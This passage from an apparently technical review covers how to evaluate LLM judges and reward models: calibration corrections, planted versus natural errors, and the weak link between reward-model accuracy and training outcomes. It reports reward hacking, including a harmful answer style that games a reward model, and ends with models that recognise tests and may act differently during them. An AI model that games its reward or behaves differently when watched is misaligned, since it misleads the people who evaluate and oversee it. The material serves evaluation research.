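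An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label. If this judge passes 80% of the new answers, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule gives a little over two correct calibration answers for each incorrect one. But choosing the mix can make the share of correct answers in the calibration set differ from the share in the new answers. This difference would bias a simple prediction-powered estimate, but not a Rogan–Gladen estimate.

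Noise from a small calibration set can also put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates in Chatbot Arena and counted how often, over 100 random splits of the data, the judge's results gave the same order as human votes.

| Judge | Share of labels used for calibration | Correct order from raw verdicts | Correct order after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
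| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped a lot when the raw order was usually wrong. With GPT-4.1, whose raw order was usually right, it did more harm than good until the calibration set was larger.

Calibration is more attractive if the same labels can be reused for many models. A team could have people label one model's answers, estimate the judge's error rates, and then correct every later model's scores without further human labeling.

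### One calibration set for several models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines this shortcut. If models A and B share the same values of *q*₁ and *q*₀, most of the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

corrected difference = (*p*(B) − *p*(A)) / *J*

As long as *J* is positive, a shared calibration therefore enlarges the raw difference between models without changing which is ahead, so it can't correct a ranking error. In the worked example, it increased the persuasive model's false lead from 4 points to 6.7. Lee and colleagues' correction could change the order of their six models because it used error rates estimated separately for each one.

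If the evaluator applies an old model's error rates to a new one, the new model's score has the following bias once the calibration set is large:

bias = [*θ*Δ*q*₁ − (1 − *θ*)Δ*q*₀] / *J*

In this formula, *θ* is the new model's true accuracy, Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the new model's *q*₁ and *q*₀ minus the old model's, and *J* is the old model's value. For the persuasive model, Δ*q*₁ is zero and Δ*q*₀ is −0.2, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 17 points. If *J* had been 0.2, the same change in specificity would have caused a bias of 50 points.

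Switching to prediction-powered inference does not avoid the problem. A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, *λ*:

estimate = true accuracy on calibration set + *λ* × (pass rate on new answers − pass rate on calibration set)

The simple version sets the weight *λ* to 1. PPI++ sets *λ* to minimise random error, so it gives a poor judge little weight and relies mostly on the human labels. That works when the labels are for answers from the model under test. If they are for answers from another model with a different accuracy, Fiedler shows that the estimate is unbiased only when *λ* = 1/*J*, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. In the prevalence-shift case, *J* is 0.6 and the judge's pass rate rose by 18 points, from 60% to 78%, so a weight of 1 gives an estimate of 50 + 18 = 68%, while a weight of 1/0.6 gives 50 + 30 = 80%.

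Fiedler then simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge had a *J* of 0.3 for one model and an equal or higher *J* for the other. As the gap in *J* widened, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction became more biased. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ remained fairly stable, but it used labels from both models.

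The results of Lee and colleagues and of Fiedler are complementary, but differ in whether the judge's error rates depend only on an answer's correctness. If they do, the same calibration set can be used for a batch with a higher share of correct answers, and for another model. If the rates also depend on which model wrote the answer, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs new error rates for each model. An evaluator needs at least some labelled answers from each new model to find out which is true.

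### A reversed result in biology

Fiedler also tested real judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the letter of its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. The trusted labels came from the answer key.

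Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were already in use and Gemma were a possible replacement with no budget for labelling. On the roughly 478 biology questions in the test set, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
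|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw results already put the wrong model ahead. With Mistral Large, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen, so the shared correction multiplied the false lead by about 2.6. A team that followed the usual advice to correct for its judge's errors and report an interval would have concluded with apparent confidence that the better model was about 33 points worse.

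This reversal occurred because the judge, Mistral Large, rejected correct answers from the better model, Gemma, not because it passed persuasive wrong ones. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. By Fiedler's formula, the lower sensitivity would reduce Gemma's score by about 49 points, while the lower specificity would raise it by only 3.

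Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The answer key records only whether the final letter was right, but the judge had to assess the reasoning. If a model reaches the right letter through bad reasoning, a careful judge should reject an answer that the key marks correct. Fiedler's *q*₁ therefore reflects both the judge's mistakes and the difference between what the judge and the key measure. A team that cares about final answers would get the wrong ranking whether or not the rejections were reasonable.

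Separate calibration avoided the confident reversal but did not give a good estimate. Rogan–Gladen's intervals were too wide to be useful, because *J* for Gemma was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. With such poor judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled calibration questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance.

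Results from other subjects show that a single accurate-looking comparison can be misleading. In law, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, although the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled out and the difference between the scores was almost correct. In engineering, the errors did not cancel out. Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 1.2 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave 9.3 points and the shared correction gave 20.8.

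Fiedler recommends reporting *q*₁, *q*₀ and *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* and its confidence interval. In biology, with Mistral Large, *J* was 0.29 lower for Gemma than for Qwen and the interval excluded zero, which was a clear warning. But a shared calibration can be unsafe even when the difference in *J* is compatible with zero. If sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by five, *J* stays the same, but the judge has become more lenient, so the new model's score is biased upwards by 0.05/*J*.

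The engineering results were similar. With Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero (−0.25 to +0.04), but specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen (interval roughly 7 to 25 points). An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as their sum.

### Why testers plant errors

Estimating specificity requires answers known to be wrong. Natural mistakes can be rare, subtle or open to dispute, and the people labelling them may miss some. Testers therefore often insert a mistake into a correct answer. They then know the right verdict without paying an expert, as well as where the error is and how serious they meant it to be.

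In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that reviews code, using bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT, along with their descriptions of those bugs. OpenAI also tested the model on naturally occurring bugs, and its trainers preferred CriticGPT's criticism of these to ChatGPT's more often than not. Training on inserted bugs can therefore help a model find natural ones, but OpenAI had to collect natural bugs to establish that.

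A tester chooses what kind of error to plant and where to put it, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur where the model is weak. A planted error may also contradict the text around it, while a model often builds on its mistake. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, describe a model that was asked to count first-place finishes in a table with 20 rows. It listed only 19 rows and repeated the omission in each of several checks.

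In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) measured how much the kind of planted error matters. They studied a metric that counts a mathematical solution as a success only if the final answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with correct answers to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made several altered copies of each. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version.

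| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the reasoning | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash's specificity is 82% when the planted errors are wrong final answers and 7% when they are wrong numbers in the reasoning. If we treat the unedited solutions as correct, *J* is 0.75 for wrong final answers and zero for wrong numbers in the reasoning. Specificity measured on planted errors therefore depends on both the judge and the errors chosen. We can't use it in the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the system under test makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions.

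V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted a wrong answer more often when the same wrong value appeared throughout the reasoning than when it appeared only in the last line. If a model's own mistakes are often consistent in this way, a test that changes only the last line would overstate how many of them these two judges catch. R1-distill, the judge that the metric's inventors used, showed the opposite pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers in both versions.

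Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic edits are somewhat unrealistic. They did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so some edits may have been harmless. Even so, approval from a judge that hardly ever notices a changed number is poor evidence that the reasoning is sound. Failing a planted-error test is stronger evidence about a judge than passing one, because a judge that catches an obvious contradiction may still miss subtler mistakes.

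### A critic trained on planted errors

Yang and colleagues compare planted and natural errors more directly. They trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as critics that check whether another model cited the wrong value from a table or left out something it should have included.

One version learned from natural mistakes that Qwen3-8B had made on WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled them. The other version learned from planted mistakes, which a program created in four ways:

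- replacing a value with one from another row
- replacing a value with one from another column
- deleting from the table a row that the answer had used
- removing a row from a list in the answer

The researchers tested the critics on 3,600 passages written by three models in response to three sets of questions. They scored each critic by F1, which combines the share of real errors it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The critic trained on natural errors beat the untrained model in every combination of model and question set, scoring 78.2% overall compared with 69.5%.

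The critic trained on planted errors improved most on passages from the same model or question set as its training data. It got worse on less similar data, as happened with FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and with Llama4-Scout, a model that answers without a long reasoning process. A team that tested the critic only on familiar tables would have seen an improvement and could have released a worse critic for financial reports.

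The way Yang and colleagues selected the planted errors may help explain the decline. They kept an altered example only if Qwen3-8B then gave a different final answer. But of Qwen3-8B's responses to WTQ that contained a natural error, 47% still reached the right final answer. A critic trained only on errors that change the final answer might learn to look for signs of a wrong result instead of comparing each value with the table.

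The comparison somewhat favours the critic trained on natural errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled both that critic's training examples and the test passages, though it had the correct answers to the questions when labelling the test passages. The critic could therefore have learned some of Sonnet's labelling tendencies as well as how to find errors. Three annotators checked 100 of the test labels and agreed with about 93% of them on average, so the labels were mostly sound. Shared tendencies also wouldn't easily explain why the other critic did worse on some data after training than before.

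### Planted errors in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, applied the method to systems that review scientific papers. They had language models insert 357 errors into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency. They then tested twelve reviewing systems on the altered papers, and on unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

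The researchers acknowledge that their mix of planted errors may not match the mix in real papers. A different mix could change which reviewer looks best. The table gives the share of planted errors that two systems found in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses several models and retrieves cited papers. Claude Code is a general coding agent that was given detailed reviewing instructions.

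| Type of error | Skepthical | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| General | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| All planted errors | 70.6% | 61.0% |

Skepthical leads by almost ten points when the four types are about equally common. If more than about 60% of errors were numerical and the rest were evenly divided, Claude Code would find more errors overall. The same reversal occurs in the customer-service example, with types of question instead of types of error. An evaluator could correct for the mix by reweighting if the detection rates for each type also held for natural errors, but that is a separate assumption and is harder to check.

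Each altered copy also contained four errors, and finding one might make a reviewer more or less likely to notice the others. The severity of the other errors had no measurable effect, but Zubeldia and colleagues could not test whether their presence mattered, because that would have required copies with a single error. Language models decided whether each review had found the planted errors, and the human check of those decisions covered only one paper.

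The unaltered papers presumably contain some natural errors, and the researchers allowed for the possibility that a reviewer's complaint about one of these papers was justified. But nobody has a complete list of the natural errors, so the benchmark can't measure what share of them a reviewer misses, which is what a journal editor would most want to know.

### When planted errors closely resemble natural ones

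One possible remedy is to make planted errors more realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested how far this helps with self-correction. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one to four wrong steps. They followed each wrong step with a statement that it was a mistake, and then with the correct step.

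For multiplication, the researchers designed the planted errors after studying mistakes that models had made, such as forgetting to carry a digit. They then collected 100 natural errors from each model and ran their error generator 10,000 times at the point where each error occurred. The generator exactly reproduced 95% to 99% of the natural errors. By the usual standard of coverage, these planted errors were nearly as good as possible.

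The models still learned mainly to recognise planted errors. The natural errors in the next table came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error was also not enough to fix it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the original mistake.

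Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context. A program that plants errors at random will often put them in steps that are easy for the model, where a wrong result stands out. The model's own errors occur where the wrong result seems right to it. Two errors can therefore look identical but differ in how hard they are for that model to detect.

The models in this experiment had to interrupt their own work and announce a mistake without being asked, whereas a judge receives a finished answer and is asked to assess it. A judge may also be much stronger than the model it grades, and may easily follow steps that the model found difficult. The tasks were simple and the models very small, so the recognition rates are not estimates of specificity for any judge in use.

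The study shows that a judge's success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when the two closely match. The risk seems greatest when the judge and the model under test are the same or closely related, since both may treat the same wrong steps as correct. An evaluator can test for this by having people label some of the model's natural errors, then comparing the judge's specificity on those and on planted ones.

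## Reward models checked on one set of answers and optimised on another

A reward model grades a system's answers, as a judge does, but it also influences which answers the system writes next. Developers usually check the reward model on answers collected before optimisation, which can then lead the system to write answers unlike any in that check.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

The standard pipeline has three steps:

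1. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people, or an AI judge, have compared.
2. They test it on pairs that they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.
3. They use the scores to improve a language model, which researchers call the policy.

The last step has two common forms. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

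The held-out pairs in step 2 come from the same source as the training pairs, so high accuracy means the reward model works on answers of that kind. But RLHF changes the answers the reward model has to score. If the reward model overrates answers that open with praise, training makes such openings more common, even if very few of the collected answers had them. Training changes P while Q stays fixed, so more held-out pairs from the same source would not cover the new answers.

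### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a low error on the reference data guarantees a good policy. They define a reward model's error as the average gap between its score and the true reward, divided by the range of true rewards. They judge the policy by its regret:

regret = (best possible reward − policy's reward) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

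Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low error but the policy that maximises its score has high regret.

A data distribution is safe, for an error limit *ε* and a regret limit *L*, if every reward model with an average error of at most *ε* on it leads only to policies with regret below *L* when its score is maximised. This is strict, since a single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a policy with regret of *L* or more makes the distribution unsafe.

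The first result is reassuring. If every possible case has some chance of appearing in the data, then a low enough error does guarantee a good policy. A summary of the paper by Lukas Fluri gives the condition, which simplifies to:

*ε* < *c* × *d* × *L*

Here *d* is the probability of the rarest pair of prompt and answer in the data, and *c* depends on the task but is never more than about 0.71. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the developer tolerates a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. Real prompts have so many possible answers that the requirement would be far stricter. A better proof could relax the condition by a factor of 1.4 at most.

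The second result starts from a fixed error limit, *ε*. The data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least *L* and all the cases it would produce have a combined probability below *ε* in the data. A reward model could then be exactly right about everything else but give the highest possible score to the bad policy's answers. Its average error would be below *ε* because those answers are so rare, yet the bad policy would maximise its score.

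Collecting different data may not help. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe once there are 1/*ε* bad policies, no two of which ever produce the same case. With *ε* = 0.01, that means 100 policies. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. It seems plausible that a chatbot has this many bad policies, because it could phrase harmful answers in many languages, formats and codes.

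### A harmful style in one answer out of 10,000

Consider a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. In Lukas Fluri's example, one style of harmful answer replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose that this style makes up one in 10,000 reference answers. True rewards range from 0 to 1, a good refusal deserves 0.95, and a harmful answer deserves 0. The reward model is right about everything except this style, to which it gives a 1:

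average error = 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.0001

The accuracy check would probably miss the mistake too. A set of 2,000 held-out pairs contains 4,000 answers, and there is a 67% chance that none of them is in this style. If one pair did include such an answer and the reward model ranked that pair wrongly, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

But a policy that maximises the score will answer every dangerous request in the harmful style, because that style scores 1 instead of 0.95. Its true reward on these requests falls from 0.95 to 0, while the developers see the average score rise from 0.95 to 1.

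Best-of-N sampling is less likely than training to produce the harmful style. If the policy uses the style in one of every 10,000 answers to dangerous requests, a batch of 16 samples contains it 0.16% of the time and a batch of 1,000 contains it 9.5% of the time. Training is not limited by the style's initial frequency, because each update can make the style more common.

### Why a penalty does not remove the problem

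Developers usually try to keep the policy close to the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the score:

objective = average score − *λ* × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/*λ*), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model almost always refuses, a harmful style with starting probability *p* will therefore take over half of the answers once its score exceeds that of a refusal by about:

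*λ* × ln(1/*p*)

With *λ* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.0001, this lead is 0.46. The penalty helps in the example, where the harmful style led by only 0.05. But reward model scores often have no upper limit. If this model gave the harmful style 1.55 instead of 1, the best policy under the penalty would use that style for about 94% of dangerous requests, and the average error would still be only 0.00016.

Rarer styles make the problem worse. If *p* falls to one in 100 million, the necessary lead doubles to 0.92, but a mistake about that style counts 10,000 times less in the average error. A reward model's mistake about a rare enough style can therefore outweigh the penalty while barely affecting the model's measured error.

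Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF. Preference data drawn from the starting model's answers are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition, since these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

### How likely the worst case is

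These worst-case theorems show that a harmful combination of reward model and policy exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. They regard their results as weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes uses, and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

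*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It studies policy gradient methods, which include PPO, in a simplified setting with a single prompt. The push an answer gets from its own score is proportional to its current probability times how far that score is above the policy's average. An answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore gets very little push at first.

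If a reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable answers, a training run of limited length provably produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. However, those answers must be exponentially less probable as the run gets longer.

This is compatible with the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, which describe the policy that fully maximises the score, because a short training run may stop long before it reaches that policy. The most dangerous mistakes in practice are probably about answers rare enough to have little effect on the accuracy check but common enough to turn up during training.

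### Choosing the best of several samples

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement in practice. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they compared its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with how much of the possible improvement the policy trained on it achieved.

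The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems to understate these figures. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

Malik and colleagues found a closer link between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task score was 0.87. The benchmark closely resembles this use because most of its questions require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, so the correlation would probably be lower among a few strong candidates.

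Accuracy suits best-of-N sampling because only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that sampling more answers also gives an imperfect reward model more chances to pick one it overrates. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes using logged data to choose N. Its method calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement over ordinary sampling for each N, then picks the N with the highest estimate.

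The type of prompt also matters. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts.

There is much less evidence on personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are generally good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best reward model's accuracy varied by topic and reached about 76% at most. The researchers then used six reward models to guide a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the policy's results was 0.26 with best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, it was 0.14 or less.

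Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model steers a policy. A random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time, and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure is based on around 1,000 pairs, but more pairs can't make up for having so few reward models.

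For best-of-N sampling, a benchmark can identify which reward models are likely to pick better answers, as long as its prompts and answers resemble those in the product. It can't show how large N can safely be, because a larger N produces rarer answers than the benchmark contains.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

For training, it matters much more whose answers the accuracy check uses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for the same policy, a version of Pythia-2.8B. They varied how many training prompts came with on-policy pairs, which are pairs of answers written by that policy, and took the remaining pairs from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They also compressed the scores of the reward model that served as their true reward, keeping the scores in the same order.

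| Reward model | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A benchmark made only of UltraFeedback answers would rank the reward model in the 0% row first among the five imperfect ones, even though that model was the least accurate on the answers it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training models and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality falls.

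In Wen and colleagues' experiments, however, on-policy answers did not consistently improve prediction. When they replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the policy's own model, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling but rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

The two studies may disagree because their reward models varied in different ways. Flipping labels probably makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, so almost any test would detect the decline. Changing the source of the training pairs can improve accuracy on one kind of answer and reduce it on another. On-policy testing therefore probably matters most when a developer compares public reward models trained on different data.

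Wen and colleagues also found that test pairs contrasting very good answers with middling ones best predicted PPO results, while pairs of middling and poor answers were more useful for best-of-N sampling. This makes sense if PPO training improves answers more than best-of-N sampling does, since the reward model then has to distinguish between answers that are already good.

### The spread of rewards

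The last column of the table shows reward variance, which also matters for training. It measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model gives three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and uses the rest of its range for answers that the policy hardly ever writes. Another gives the same three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy and lead to the same best-of-N choice.

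In training, the first reward model gives the policy much less to learn from, because each answer's score is close to the average. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as:

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times larger. In the paper's experiment, the perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did.

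After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations come from only six reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where training with an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce true quality.

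Because reward variance depends on the policy's own answers, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models with several policies, and none was best for all of them. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance every time. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

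### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, so low scores on RewardBench 2 were informative. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60.

Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. Some of the best reward models on the benchmark started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to hurt results. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO.

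Malik and colleagues attribute this to whether the reward model is on-policy. However, a reward model from another lineage differs in its starting weights as well as its training, so the exact cause is unclear. They also tested only reward models that tokenise text the same way as the policy, and unrelated models might behave differently.

### Newer tests of training results

Later studies have found even weaker links between accuracy and training results. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small policies with 13 reward models. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. In the table, 0.87 is an ordinary correlation and the other figures are rank correlations.

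| Test | Reward models | Best-of-N sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for sampling, 17 for training | 0.87 | Levels off among decent reward models |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

One reason for the weak link is that some of a reward model's errors have little effect on training. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers an average score of 0.6, and in a test pair it gives 0.4 to the worse answer and 0.3 to the better one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but training is unlikely to push the policy towards the worse answer, because its score is below average. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them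 also stayed below 0.4.

Some reward model errors even help training. In one simulation, the true reward was 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, and the policy started out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. When trained on the true reward, the policy got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. It reached the best answer sooner when trained with a reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1.

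Giving less weight to test pairs with improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions, so mistakes about rare answers were probably not the main reason that accuracy predicted so little in these runs. Changing the weights could not test the effect of bad answers that were missing from the test pairs.

Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain each verdict in words. Their scores on RewardBench 2 were close, at 87.9 for Qwen3-14B and 88.5 for RRM-32B. When each was used to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

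On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues report that sound reasoning predicts training results better than accuracy alone. But another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which reasons were sound, and the reason a model writes may not be what produced its verdict.

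The clearest case of more accurate reward models training worse policies comes from creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reason before choosing the better of two stories with reward models that give only a verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when both kinds were used to train policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only model reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. A reasoning model that was 79.2% accurate partway through its own training also trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

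These results depend on what counts as a better story. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as their standard. It also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured the same kinds of story as the verdict-only models. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

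A high rating could also hide an obvious fault. In one of the settings where the verdict-only model won, 94% of its policy's stories opened with the same line. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem with length. When the reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy tended to get higher scores by writing longer answers. Length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on separate pairs of answers can't reveal a repeated opening line, which shows up only across many answers from the trained policy.

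A benchmark can rule out very poor reward models for training, but it can't show which of several decent ones will produce the best policy. Finding that out takes short training runs with the actual policy, followed by trusted labels on its answers. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model as it is.

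## Tests that the model can tell from real use

Even trusted labels on a new policy's answers describe only how it behaved during the check. The system under test did not cause any of the mismatches described so far. A search engine, for example, handles a query the same way whether a tester or a student sends it. But a language model can detect signs of a test in its input and behave differently because of them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test.

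The problem reached the general press in October 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that it was being tested and sometimes told the testers so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

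### Three meanings of evaluation awareness

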